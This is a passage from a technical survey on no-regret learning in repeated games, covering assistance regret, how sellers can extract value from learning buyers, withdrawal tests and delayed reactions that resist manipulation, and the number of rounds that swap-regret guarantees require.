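Adaptation can make learning difficult even when both parties want the same thing. In an *assistance game*, a person has a preference that may change every round. The person acts first, an assistant sees the action but not the preference, and both receive the same reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) measures success by *assistance regret*, the gap between the pair's total reward and what the best fixed pair of rules, one for each party, would have earned.

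Their efficient algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall of order n^(3/4). The shortfall drops to order √n if the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of plan. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage with a comparable shortfall, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

All these guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance when preferences may depend on earlier rounds. Their own method is also vulnerable in that case because it reuses the same random draw in every round to keep the person's plan stable. An adaptive process could infer the draw from past actions, as it could infer the head starts in perturbed follow the leader.

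Assistance regret also has the limitation that policy regret was meant to remove. It compares pairs of rules on the preferences that actually occurred, so if an assistant's actions influence what the person later wants, it leaves out the preferences the person would have developed with a different assistant.

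## Private information, delayed reaction and withdrawal

Every kind of regret measures the rewards a learner earns or misses but leaves out the information its actions reveal. A source can use that information to offer the learner worse terms for the rest of the game. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) shows that vanishing external regret is enough to give the source this opportunity.

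### Probing for a buyer's value

In one example, the source of feedback is a seller who posts a price in every round, and the learner is a buyer who either pays it or declines and gets nothing. The item is worth either 0.2 or 0.4 to the buyer. This value never changes, and only the buyer knows it. The seller thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.2.

If the seller had to keep one price for the whole game, it would choose 0.2. Both kinds of buyer accept that price, so the seller earns 0.2 per round. A price of 0.4 would attract only the buyer with the higher value and earn 0.16 on average.

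If the buyer uses the bandit algorithm EXP3, the seller can do better in two phases:

1. **Probing.** The seller posts 0.3. Buying now loses 0.1 per round if the item is worth 0.2 and gains 0.1 if it is worth 0.4, so EXP3 drifts towards staying out in the first case and towards buying in the second.
2. **Extraction.** The seller infers the value from the number of purchases and posts a price just below it, 0.19 or 0.39, until the end. Buying gains 0.01 per round at that price, so EXP3 shifts towards buying.

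In a game of a million rounds, 10,000 rounds of probing are enough to distinguish a value of 0.4 from a value of 0.2. At the learning rate Okumura gives, EXP3 buys in about 57 per cent of the probing rounds if the value is 0.4 and in about 43 per cent if it is 0.2, a gap far larger than chance variation.

As the horizon grows, the seller's average revenue per round approaches 0.39 from one kind of buyer and 0.19 from the other, or 0.27 across both. The buyer keeps only 0.01 per round, whereas a buyer with the higher value would have kept 0.2 under the best single price. In shorter games the seller has to leave the buyer more than 0.01, because EXP3 reacts slowly to such a small gain.

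### Why low swap regret does not help

Okumura proves that, against any algorithm with vanishing external regret, a source can bring its average payoff arbitrarily close to the learner's value, whatever that value is, if the game is long enough.

The proof only needs a limit R on the learner's total regret. During the probing phase, the learner cannot rule out that all later rewards will be zero. In that case it could not make up earlier losses, so its regret in the probing phase alone must stay below R. In the example, a learner with value 0.4 loses 0.1 each time it stays out, so it does so at most 10R times on average. Likewise, a learner with value 0.2 buys at most 10R times on average. If the phase lasts 20R/e rounds, the probability that the learner takes the wrong action in at least half of them is therefore at most e. Because R grows more slowly than the horizon, the phase's share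 of the game shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. With more than two possible values, the source tests for the highest first and then works downwards.

This general argument works only for very long games. With the bandit bound from the first section and an error probability of 5 per cent, it requires 1.24 million rounds of probing in a game of one million rounds, and 1.2 per cent of the rounds in a game of ten billion. As the example shows, EXP3 reveals its value much sooner than that.

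Low swap regret offers no protection either, because it implies low external regret. This is consistent with the theorem that a source cannot beat its Stackelberg value against a learner with vanishing swap regret, since that value depends on the learner's payoffs. A seller who knew that the item was worth 0.4 could charge 0.4 in every round, so its Stackelberg value would be 0.4. The two-phase seller earns slightly less than this, so it does not manipulate the learner in the technical sense. The theorem limits what a source can gain once it knows the learner's payoffs, while Okumura asks what it can gain by finding them out. His benchmark is the 0.2 per round that the seller could earn without ever learning the value.

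Probing works because the value stays the same from round to round. If a new value is drawn at random in every round, as in the market that Braverman and colleagues studied, past values don't help the seller price the current item.

An earlier result by Brown and colleagues implies Okumura's for learners whose regret stays low at every point of the game. Okumura does not need that condition because the buyer can stay out.

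Some popular bandit algorithms do well against rewards drawn from a fixed distribution without having vanishing external regret. Okumura shows that three of them are also open to full extraction:

- *Uniform exploration* tries every action equally often and then keeps the best one. *Successive elimination* drops actions as soon as they look clearly worse than another. The source can give the item away for one action until the algorithm has discarded all the others, and then charge more for it than any buyer would willingly pay.
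- *UCB* adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average and plays the action with the highest sum. Early in a long game this makes it go through all the actions in turn, and on the second pass it starts with those that paid best on the first. If one action offered the item at 0.3, a learner with value 0.4 returns to it before it tries staying out again, and a learner with value 0.2 does so afterwards. The order gives the value away within a few rounds.

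### Testing for a change of terms

The remedy that Okumura proposes is to settle the terms of trade before the learner's behaviour depends on its value, and to leave if they change afterwards. His simpler algorithm, *UE-Trigger*, has three phases:

1. **Explore.** The learner plays every action equally often in a fixed rotation, whatever its value. It records how often each action brought the item and what it cost, and then picks the action that was best given its own value.
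2. **Exploit and test.** The learner keeps playing that action. In every round it updates two confidence intervals, one for how often it gets the item and one for the average payment, and compares them with the intervals from the first phase.
3. **Withdraw.** As soon as either new interval no longer overlaps the old one, the learner stays out for the rest of the game.

The source sees nothing in the first phase that depends on the learner's value, so it has to choose its terms without knowing it. If it worsens the terms later, it loses all further revenue.

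In the example with a million rounds, the learner plays each action about 24,000 times in the first phase. After s observations, the test's confidence intervals extend √(2 ln n / s) on either side of the average, so the interval for the price extends about 0.034 each way. Suppose the seller charges 0.2 at first and raises the price to 0.3 in the second phase. The price intervals from the two phases separate after about 6,300 rounds. By then the seller has gained about 630 extra, but it gives up 0.2 in each of the roughly 900,000 remaining rounds.

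Okumura proves two guarantees for long games. If the source draws its terms independently from one fixed distribution, the learner's average payoff approaches that of the best action. If the source knows the algorithm and maximises its expected revenue, the learner's long-run payoff is at least what it would get if the source knew only the probabilities of the different values and set the fixed terms that were best for itself.

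The second guarantee is worth 0.2 per round to a buyer with value 0.4, since the best single price here is 0.2. But if the seller thought 0.4 was the more likely value, its best single price would be 0.4 and the guarantee would be worth nothing to that buyer. The algorithm stops the seller from using what it learns during the game, but does not protect the buyer from a high price the seller would have charged anyway.

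UE-Trigger learns more slowly than the best algorithms because its first phase is long. A second algorithm, *UE-SE-Trigger*, shortens that phase to √n plays of each action. It then runs successive elimination, with a separate test for every action it plays. Its regret against a fixed distribution grows at the best possible rate, but with a shorter first phase the test is less sensitive. For a million rounds, Okumura's formulas give:

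| Algorithm | Plays of each action in the first phase | Uncertainty about the initial price | Growth of total regret, apart from logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UE-Trigger | 24,000 | ±0.034 | n^(2/3) |
| UE-SE-Trigger | 1,000 | ±0.17 | √n |

Against UE-SE-Trigger, the seller could raise the average price from 0.2 to 0.36 without setting off the test, taking most of the 0.2 the buyer is supposed to keep. The test would become as sensitive as UE-Trigger's only in a game of more than a billion rounds. Both guarantees hold in the limit, so they don't rule out this loss.

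### When withdrawal works

Okumura assumes that the learner can always choose, without penalty, an action that gives it a payoff of exactly zero. A buyer with other places to shop is in this position. But a merchant who has built a business around one marketplace may lose a great deal by leaving, and the marketplace can take advantage of that. Withdrawal also has to hurt the source. A seller who could sell the same item to somebody else would have little to fear from a buyer's withdrawal.

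The threat also has to be credible. Once the price has risen to 0.3, a buyer with value 0.4 still gains 0.1 from every purchase, so it loses by staying out for good. Whoever runs the algorithm will be tempted to restart it, and a seller who expects this can raise the price anyway. Okumura therefore treats the algorithm as a commitment the learner makes before the game and cannot revise. He also assumes the source knows the algorithm. A platform that doesn't know about the test may trigger it through routine experiments, which leaves both sides with nothing.

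False alarms are rare only if the terms come from one fixed distribution. Real prices also change with the seasons, competition and costs. The test cannot distinguish such changes from attempts at extraction, and it is as sensitive to favourable changes as to unfavourable ones. If the seller cut its price from 0.2 to 0.1, UE-Trigger would leave as quickly as after a rise to 0.3 and would never return. A false alarm costs the learner everything it would have earned in the remaining rounds. For a buyer with value 0.4 and a price of 0.2, an alarm halfway through a million rounds costs 100,000.

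### Sources that give up reward now to mislead later

The buyer in Okumura's example reveals its value because it follows a predictable algorithm. A buyer who plans ahead would try to hide its value, and the seller would then have to learn it. From here on, the seller is the learner and the buyer is the source of feedback. The learner sets a price and updates it based on the source's replies. The learner now moves first in every round, so the Stackelberg value is what it could earn if it knew the source's payoffs.

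Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to the buyer and the price is 0.3. The buyer gains 0.1 by buying now. But if one refusal made the seller cut the price to 0.2 from the next round on, the buyer would gain an extra 0.1 in every later round. Refusing is therefore worthwhile unless the buyer cares very little about the future. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns the wrong value.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the learner should react late. They assume that the source discounts the future by a factor γ below 1, so that a reward t rounds from now is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward today. The factor can reflect impatience or doubt about whether the source will still be taking part. If the learner uses a reply only after a delay of D rounds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything the source could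 gain by a misleading reply is worth at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

A source that maximises its discounted total will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below ε, it is enough to choose

D ≥ ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

For ε = 0.01, the required delays are:

| Discount factor γ | Value of receiving 1 in every round from now on | Delay D |
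|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 |

In the example with γ = 0.9, a refusal that lowers the price from the next round on is worth 0.9 to the buyer and costs it 0.1. If the price reacts only after 22 rounds, the refusal is worth slightly less than 0.1, so the buyer is better off buying.

This defence protects the learner because the benefits of misleading it come too late to matter to the source. The source may remember everything, whereas the blocks in the previous section work by giving it time to forget.

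A delay does not make the source completely honest. The buyer may still refuse a price of 0.399, because it loses only 0.001 by doing so. The learner therefore needs an algorithm that tolerates dishonest replies that lose the source only a little. This is fairly easy in pricing, because such a buyer behaves like one with a slightly different value. In other games, a small sacrifice by the source can harm the learner greatly. For example, an attacker who finds two targets almost equally attractive may choose either, and one of them may matter far more to the defender.

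Haghtalab and colleagues handle this case with a search method called Clinch. The defender divides its guards among the targets, and the attacker sees how well each target is covered before choosing one. The best plan that wastes no guards on unattractive targets also leaves the attacker worst off. So when the attacker strikes a target, the defender can conclude that this plan covers that target at least as well as the current plan does. If the attacker's choice is off by ε, this conclusion weakens only in proportion to ε, so the search still ends near the best plan.

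The delay slows learning. The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy acts once every D rounds, but this can multiply the regret by D. Working in batches often adds less regret. In each batch, the learner takes a planned list of actions and looks at the replies only at the end. For pricing, the total regret is then of order √n + 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors, so the source's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

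If the learner doesn't know γ, it can run several copies of its algorithm with longer and longer delays and combine their results. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this works for pricing and for security games, although the regret again grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

### Learning what a user believes

A related problem arises when the learner controls information instead of prices. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a platform that sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed. For each request, the platform privately estimates whether the chance of success is high or low, then advises the user to proceed or stop. The platform earns more if the user proceeds, so it wants to recommend proceeding even for some requests with a low chance of success. How often it can do so depends on how optimistic the user is, which the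 platform doesn't know.

Suppose the user gains 0.5 by proceeding when the chance is high, loses 0.5 when it is low, and gets 0 by stopping. Before hearing any advice, the user believes that 30 per cent of requests have a high chance. The platform recommends proceeding for all requests with a high chance and for a share q of the others. The user then follows the recommendation as long as

0.3 ≥ 0.7q,

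which means that q can be at most 3/7, or about 0.43.

The platform can find this limit by binary search if the user thinks only about the current round. For example, it tries 0.5 and the user stops, then it tries 0.25 and 0.375 and the user proceeds both times. Each reply halves the range of possible limits.

A user who plans ahead may stop at 0.25 to seem more sceptical, hoping the platform will then send fewer misleading recommendations. Li and Lin's algorithm therefore records the user's first reply to the recommendation, keeps q fixed for another m rounds, and only then updates it. The algorithm ignores all replies during the wait, because a reply near the end would otherwise affect the advice almost at once, making the delay useless.

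By the same calculation as before, a misleading reply gains the user at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ). At q = 0.25, a user told to proceed assigns a 63 per cent probability to the chance being high, so stopping lowers the user's expected payoff by 0.13. For γ = 0.9, a wait of m = 41 rounds is enough to make misleading the platform unprofitable. When q is close to its limit of 3/7, the user still has little to lose by misleading the platform, but the resulting error in the estimate is also small.

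The platform needs about 20 updates to find the limit to within a millionth. If γ = 0.9, each update requires a wait of about 150 rounds, so the search takes only about 3,000 rounds in total. These estimates leave out constants that depend on the payoffs. For a horizon of n, the number of updates and the length of each wait both grow with ln n, so the total regret is of order (ln n)².

The platform cannot treat its final estimate as exact, because the user would never proceed if it set q even slightly above 3/7. Li and Lin therefore adjust the advice so that it still persuades users whose beliefs differ a little from the estimate. They prove the same rate against two benchmarks. The first is n times the best the platform could do in a single round if it knew the user's belief. The second, which can be higher, is the best it could do over the whole game with a strategy that also reacts to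 the user's past actions.

In this case, resistance to manipulation protects the party that gives misleading advice. The user replied deceptively to get more honest recommendations, and the delay makes doing so no longer worthwhile.

The defence also depends on the source discounting the future. Li and Lin show that if the source cares about all future rounds equally, no algorithm gives the learner vanishing regret.

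### A limited budget for manipulation

A patient source may still be unable to mislead the learner much, for example because large deviations would attract attention. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a source that doesn't discount the future but has a fixed budget for manipulation.

The source has a private type, which is a number that affects both sides' costs. In every round, the learner forms an estimate z of this type and uses it to set an incentive. The source then acts, and the learner sees the action with some random noise. If the source departs by an amount m from the action that is best for it in that round, its expected cost is

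c₁·m² + c₂·(z − z*)² + a constant,

where c₁ and c₂ are positive and z* is the estimate the source would like the learner to have. Unless the type is zero, z* is never the true type. The source therefore accepts a cost now (the first term) in order to move the learner's later estimates towards z* (the second). The budget, C, limits the expected total of c₁·m² over the game.

Güçlü and colleagues prove that the learner's best achievable total regret is of order

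max{ln n, min{C, n}}.

Over n rounds, noise alone makes regret of order ln n unavoidable, and a budget of smaller order does not change that rate. With a budget of √n, regret grows like √n, so regret per round still goes to zero. If the budget grows in proportion to n, so does the regret, and the learner never reaches its benchmark.

The lower bound comes from imitation. Suppose the learner could identify two similar types very accurately. A source of one type could then behave exactly like the other whenever it preferred to be mistaken for it. If the source can do this and gains from it, the learner cannot be that accurate for both types.

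A simple rule achieves the best rate. The learner corrects each observation for the influence of its own estimate and averages the results over all past rounds. The learner doesn't need to know the budget, and both bounds hold even if the source isn't perfectly rational.

Güçlü and colleagues also found that a little manipulation can help the learner. In their example, the type is either −1 or 1, and the learner uses a crude rule that relies on the latest observation alone. Without manipulation, its estimate averages only 0.46 times the true type. The source would like the estimate to be three times the true type, so it pushes the estimate away from zero and at first brings it closer to the truth:

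| Budget per round | Average estimate, as a multiple of the true type | Learner's long-run regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.48 | 0.1457 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.1546 |

With the largest budget in the table, the estimate is even more accurate, but the source's distorted actions now increase the learner's loss by more than the better estimate reduces it. Even the largest benefit is only about 0.3 per cent of the learner's regret, and it disappears if the learner's loss depends more heavily on the source's action. The benefit also exists only because the crude rule is biased. With the averaging rule and no manipulation, the learner's regret per round would tend to zero.

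## How many rounds the guarantees need

Most of the guarantees so far hold in the limit of infinitely many rounds. In a game of fixed length, the source's payoff is at most V + C·r, where r is the learner's swap regret, so the learner's protection depends on the constant C and on how fast r falls.

### Small payoff differences

Hartline gives a game in which C can be as large as one likes. The source's payoff comes first, and e is a small positive number:

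| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, e |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The source gains only from (Up, Left). But if there is any chance of Up, the learner prefers Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. Each round of (Up, Left) gives the source 1 and gives the learner e less than Right would. If the learner's swap regret is r per round, this pair can occur in a fraction r/e of rounds. The source then averages r/e more than its Stackelberg value, so C is 1/e.

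Suppose e is 0.05 and the learner's algorithm is tuned for rewards between 0 and 1. With two actions, the improved Blum–Mansour bound on swap regret is 2·√(2 ln 2 / n), and dividing it by e gives the second column below. The third column applies the same bound to an algorithm tuned for rewards between 0 and e. The last two columns give the source's actual average against exponential weights, which has low swap regret when there are only two actions. The source does best against it by playing Up in every round, because Down earns nothing and leaves the learner's totals unchanged.

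| Rounds | Bound, tuned to [0, 1] | Bound, tuned to [0, e] | Actual, tuned to [0, 1] | Actual, tuned to [0, e] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.024 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.047 | 0.0024 | 0.017 | 0.0008 |

The first bound is uninformative at 100 rounds, since the source can never average more than 1. At 10,000 rounds it is about three times what the source actually gets. These are upper bounds, and most of the remaining excess comes from poor tuning. When the learner tunes its algorithm to the true range, e cancels out of the bound.

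Tuning helps this much only because all of the learner's payoffs are small. If a third action could give the learner a loss of 1, the range would be at least 1 again, while the difference between Left and Right would still be 0.05. The learner may also not know the range in advance. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives a method that works without knowing it, but the fast rate requires every player to use the method, which an exploitative source has no reason to do.

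### What the source can count on and what it might gain

Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, bound how far the source's payoff can lie from its Stackelberg value. Against a learner with average regret r, the source can guarantee itself the Stackelberg value minus an amount of order √r. If r is the learner's swap regret, the source can exceed that value by at most an amount of order r.

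Conitzer's game from the first section shows where the square root comes from. The Stackelberg value there is 2.5, and the source approaches it by playing Up slightly less than half of the time. Suppose it plays Up with probability 1/2 − m. Right is then the learner's best reply, and each round of Left costs the learner 2m on average. With average regret r, the learner can play Left in a share r/(2m) of the rounds. Each of those rounds costs the source 2, so the source can count on

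2.5 − m − r/m.

If the margin m is small, the learner loses little from each mistake and can make many of them. A larger margin makes mistakes rarer but lowers the source's payoff in every round. The best compromise is m = √r, which guarantees the source a payoff of 2.5 − 2√r.

To get more than 2.5, the source has to play Up more than half the time while the learner stays with Right. If the source plays Up with probability 1/2 + m, it gains m per round and the learner loses 2m. The source's excess over 2.5 is therefore at most r/2.

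With r = 0.01, the source's average lies between 2.3 and 2.505. The improved Blum–Mansour bound guarantees swap regret this low after about 55,000 rounds. Since the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, halving the possible excess takes four times as many rounds, and halving the possible shortfall takes sixteen times as many.

The shortfall is this large because low average regret allows occasional large mistakes. If the learner always played actions within r of the best one, a margin just above r/2 would keep it on Right, and the source would lose only about r/2.

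Lin and Chen also proved that the source cannot always avoid the square root by adapting. In their example, which resembles the platform that advises users whether to proceed, the source earns 1 whenever the learner proceeds. The learner gains 1 by proceeding with a good request and loses 1 with a bad one. If 30 per cent of requests are good, the source's Stackelberg value is 0.6. Whatever strategy the source uses, some learner with an average swap regret of 0.02 limits the source to about 0.46. The most the source could get from any such learner is 0.62.

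These results cover contracts, persuasion and ordinary games, as long as the learner has no private information. In an ordinary game, their upper bound on the excess is D·r/G. D is the most the source can change its own payoff by changing its choice while the learner's action stays the same. G is a margin such that, for each of the learner's actions, the source has a strategy that makes that action better for the learner than every other action by at least G.

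In the three-action game, D is 4 and G is only 0.1, because Left never beats Right by more than that. The formula gives 40r, whereas the exact limit is 2r. The formula is easy to calculate from the payoff tables, but relying on it would take 400 times as many rounds to guarantee the same excess. It doesn't apply to Hartline's game, because Left is never strictly better than Right there.

### Very many actions

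The Blum–Mansour method needs about 4k·ln k/r² rounds to reduce swap regret to r when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For r = 0.1, this is about 9,200 rounds with ten actions and 5.5 billion with a million actions. Reducing external regret to the same level with a million actions would take only about 5,500 rounds. Blum and Mansour asked whether a faster method existed, and two groups independently found one in 2023. Peng and Rubinstein built theirs from exponential weights, while Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues showed in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* that a faster method can be built from any algorithm with low external regret.

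The method runs several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. With three copies and 1,000 rounds, the schedule could be:

| Copy | Changes its probabilities | Starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | every 100 rounds | never |
| Medium | every 10 rounds | every 100 rounds |
| Fast | every round | every 10 rounds |

Each copy updates using the average rewards since its last update. In every round, the learner picks one of the three copies at random and draws an action from that copy's probabilities.

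To see why this keeps swap regret low, let B(m) be the average reward from playing the best fixed action in each block of m rounds. Shorter blocks allow better timing, so B(1) is the highest and B(1,000) the lowest. Let s be the most external regret per round that a copy can have between two fresh starts. The slow copy then earns at least B(1,000) − s. Since it keeps the same probabilities for 100 rounds at a time, no replacement rule could have earned more than B(100) in its place. The possible gains from replacing each copy's actions are therefore at most:

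- slow: B(100) − B(1,000) + s
- medium: B(10) − B(100) + s
- fast: B(1) − B(10) + s

Averaging these cancels the intermediate terms and leaves [B(1) − B(1,000)]/3 + s. This is at most 1/3 + s because rewards lie between 0 and 1. In general, d copies that each make M updates between fresh starts need Mᵈ rounds and have swap regret of at most 1/d + s.

The number of actions affects only M, which grows with ln k. But accuracy is expensive, because halving 1/d means doubling d, which squares the number of rounds. The next table compares the two methods, using Hartline's bound for exponential weights and the best choice of d:

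| Actions | Blum–Mansour, r = 0.5 | Copies at different speeds, r = 0.5 | Blum–Mansour, r = 0.1 | Copies at different speeds, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 980 million | 2.8 million | 10⁶⁰ |
| 1 million | 220 million | 7.9 billion | 5.5 billion | 4 × 10⁶³ |
| 10¹² | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 63 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁶⁷ |

At r = 0.5, the new method needs fewer rounds once there are more than about 60 million actions. At r = 0.1, it needs fewer rounds only above about 10⁷¹ actions, where no game could last long enough for either method's guarantee to apply. A swap regret of half the reward range rarely gives a useful cap on the source's payoff, so the new method matters mostly for theory and for computing rough correlated equilibria in very large games. It also works for some infinite sets of actions and avoids the system of equations that the Blum–Mansour method solves every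 round.

Both groups measure regret on the learner's probabilities rather than on the actions it draws. This is enough to limit manipulation because the source chooses its play before the draw, so its expected payoff depends only on these probabilities. The proof of the cap still works when these probabilities replace the shares of rounds.

With bandit feedback, the number of rounds that Dagan and colleagues' method needs for any fixed accuracy grows only slightly faster than k, whereas for earlier methods it grew like k²·ln k.

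### How much of this cost is unavoidable

Peng and Rubinstein also proved that when there are many more actions than rounds, a source can force swap regret per round of order 1/ln n, even if it fixes all rewards in advance. Halving this regret therefore requires squaring the number of rounds. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) gives the best upper bound as order ln ln(kn)/ln n, so the worst-case guarantee can't improve much.

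Dagan and colleagues' lower bound uses actions that can earn rewards only during nested stretches of the game. One action can earn rewards throughout, two others during one half each, four during one quarter each, and so on. In each round, the source rewards one of the currently active actions, favouring those with shorter stretches. A learner that plays a long-lasting action during the first half of its stretch accumulates regret relative to the action specific to that half. It could make up for this in the second half, when the more specific action no longer earns rewards. To prevent that, the source flips a coin halfway through each stretch and, on heads, transfers the remaining rewards to a counterpart of the long-lasting action. The source's strategy doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm.

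A learner can escape this trade-off only if its actions have useful structure. If an action is a single number and losses are convex, as when a forecaster's loss is the squared error, nearby actions have similar results. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves total swap regret of order √n in this case, up to logarithmic factors, even though there are infinitely many actions. The previous best was of order n^(2/3).

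Fewer rounds can also suffice when only a few of a game's actions matter. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) describes a learner that starts with a small set of actions and adds new ones when they are best responses. If the relevant actions form a hidden set of size q, total swap regret is of order √(n·q³·ln q), however many other actions there are. With ten relevant actions and a million rounds, that is about 0.05 per round, ignoring constants. The Blum–Mansour bound for a million actions would still be vacuous after that many rounds.

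Sequential games like poker also have structure, but it is not enough to avoid an exponential number of rounds. A full plan for such a game specifies a move for every situation, so 100 yes-or-no decisions allow 2¹⁰⁰ plans, even though the payoffs follow from a much smaller game tree. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves that in games with d decision points, a source can keep swap regret above r for a number of rounds that is exponential in the smaller of d^(1/14) and r^(−1/6). *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) notes that the same limit applies to bandit problems in which each action is a combination of smaller choices.

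### Protection without full swap regret

A learner in a sequential game can prevent manipulation without keeping full swap regret low. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduced *profile swap regret* for games with sequential moves or private types. In such games, the same mixed strategy can come from different mixtures of plans. For example, a player who makes two decisions and says yes to each half of the time may be mixing "yes to both" with "no to both", or mixing the two plans that say yes once. A replacement rule could treat these mixtures very differently.

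Profile swap regret avoids this ambiguity in three steps:

1. Record how the two sides' strategies varied together, averaged over the whole game.
2. Split this record into a weighted mixture of pairs, each with one strategy for the learner and one for the source, and add up what the learner would have gained by playing a best reply in each pair.
3. Choose the split that makes this total as small as possible.

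Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a learner is non-manipulable in these games exactly when its profile swap regret vanishes. Calculating this regret from a finished game is NP-hard, but they found an efficient algorithm that keeps it low. If d numbers can describe the strategies, the source's total gain above its Stackelberg value over n rounds is at most of order √(dn). For d = 100 and a million rounds, that is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants.

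The learner must either see the source's actual strategy in every round or, if it sees only its own rewards, meet the stricter condition of low *polytope swap regret*. A simpler option is to consider only replacement rules that are linear in the learner's strategy. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves that the lowest achievable total regret of this kind is of order d·√n, but it isn't clear how well keeping this regret low protects against manipulation.

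### Average play and the last round

The rock-paper-scissors players who cycled endlessly had no swap regret, so low average regret doesn't mean that play settles down. Play can keep cycling even in a zero-sum game such as Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose play repeats the cycle (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, tails), (tails, heads). Each side of one coin meets both sides of the other equally often, so neither player has any swap regret. Average play matches the equilibrium, in which both players flip fair coins, although the cycle fixes both players' choices in every round.

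Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider show in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* that in almost all symmetric zero-sum games, two players that run the same low-swap-regret algorithm from the same starting point will play close to the Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In their simulation of rock-paper-scissors, exponential weights kept circling the equilibrium while the Blum–Mansour method approached it.

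Symmetry matters because both players use the same probabilities in each round. If each plays rock with probability p, the chance that both play it is p². Average play approaches the equilibrium, so the average of p approaches 1/3 and the average of p² approaches 1/9. The variance of p, which is the average of p² minus the square of the average of p, therefore tends to zero, so p is close to 1/3 in almost every round. This argument doesn't apply to the Matching Pennies cycle, because the players' choices differ. Even where it does apply, the players may be far from the equilibrium in any particular round, including the last.

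Other dynamics never settle. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes games in which replicator dynamics, a continuous-time relative of exponential weights, are chaotic even though swap regret per round falls as fast as 1/n. When all players run suitable algorithms, average play can approach a correlated equilibrium much faster than the usual 1/√n. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* credits Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) with algorithms whose total swap regret grows only polylogarithmically with n. These fast rates depend on the other players' algorithms and don't hold against an adaptive source.

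An average guarantee also allows the source to take all of its gains in one stretch. In Hartline's game with e = 0.05, the bound of 0.047 after a million rounds totals 47,000. A learner could therefore play perfectly until the last 47,000 rounds, lose to the source in every one of them, and still meet the bound.

### Unknown horizons

The standard learning rate for k actions and n rounds, √(ln k / n), depends on the number of rounds, which the learner may not know in advance. Suppose a learner with ten actions and rewards between 0 and 1 uses exponential weights. If it tunes the rate for 10,000 rounds, its average external regret per round is at most 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. If the game continues, this bound never falls below 0.015, whereas a learner tuned for a million rounds would have a bound of 0.003 after a million rounds. If the learner tunes for a million rounds but the game stops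 after 10,000, the bound is 0.15 instead of 0.03.

A learner that doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can simply restart at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, tuning each run to its own length. The regret bounds of the runs form a geometric series, so their sum is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known number of rounds. This also works for swap regret, because the best single replacement rule for the whole game cannot gain more than the best rules for the separate runs combined. The learner can avoid most of the extra regret by gradually lowering its learning rate instead of restarting.

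### Restarting when the source changes

The source itself may also change, for instance when a marketplace gets a new owner with different aims. Low swap regret over the whole game doesn't prevent large losses after such a change, because a replacement that would have helped afterwards may have done harm before. A learner that knows when the source changes can start afresh each time. With j equally long stretches, the improved Blum–Mansour bound then becomes

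2h·√(j·k·ln k / n)

per round. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it is 0.10 for one stretch, 0.19 for four and 0.96 for a hundred.

If the learner doesn't know when changes happen, it can restart on a fixed schedule. Frequent restarts limit the damage from each change but leave the learner less time to learn. Suppose that the source changes ten times in a million rounds and the learner has ten actions. In the worst case, each change ruins the whole run in which it occurs. Counting each ruined run as a complete loss, the best interval between restarts is about 6,100 rounds:

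| What the learner faces | Bound on swap regret per round |
|---|---|
| No changes | 0.01 |
| Ten evenly spaced changes at known times | 0.03 |
| Ten changes at unknown times | 0.18 |

With the best interval, total regret grows like n^(2/3), the same rate as for learners that play in blocks against a source with limited memory.

A third option is to restart whenever the source's behaviour seems to have changed, but an adaptive source could exploit this by faking a change. In Hartline's game, exponential weights tuned to rewards between 0 and 1 lets the source average 0.16 over 10,000 rounds but only 0.017 over a million. If the source could trigger a restart every 10,000 rounds without giving up much reward, it could keep averaging close to 0.16 for the whole million. It can't do this if the learner restarts on a fixed schedule, or if the learner never restarts but keeps its regret low over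 every long stretch, like the forecasters that Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang studied.

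## Training loops in which the reward model is retrained

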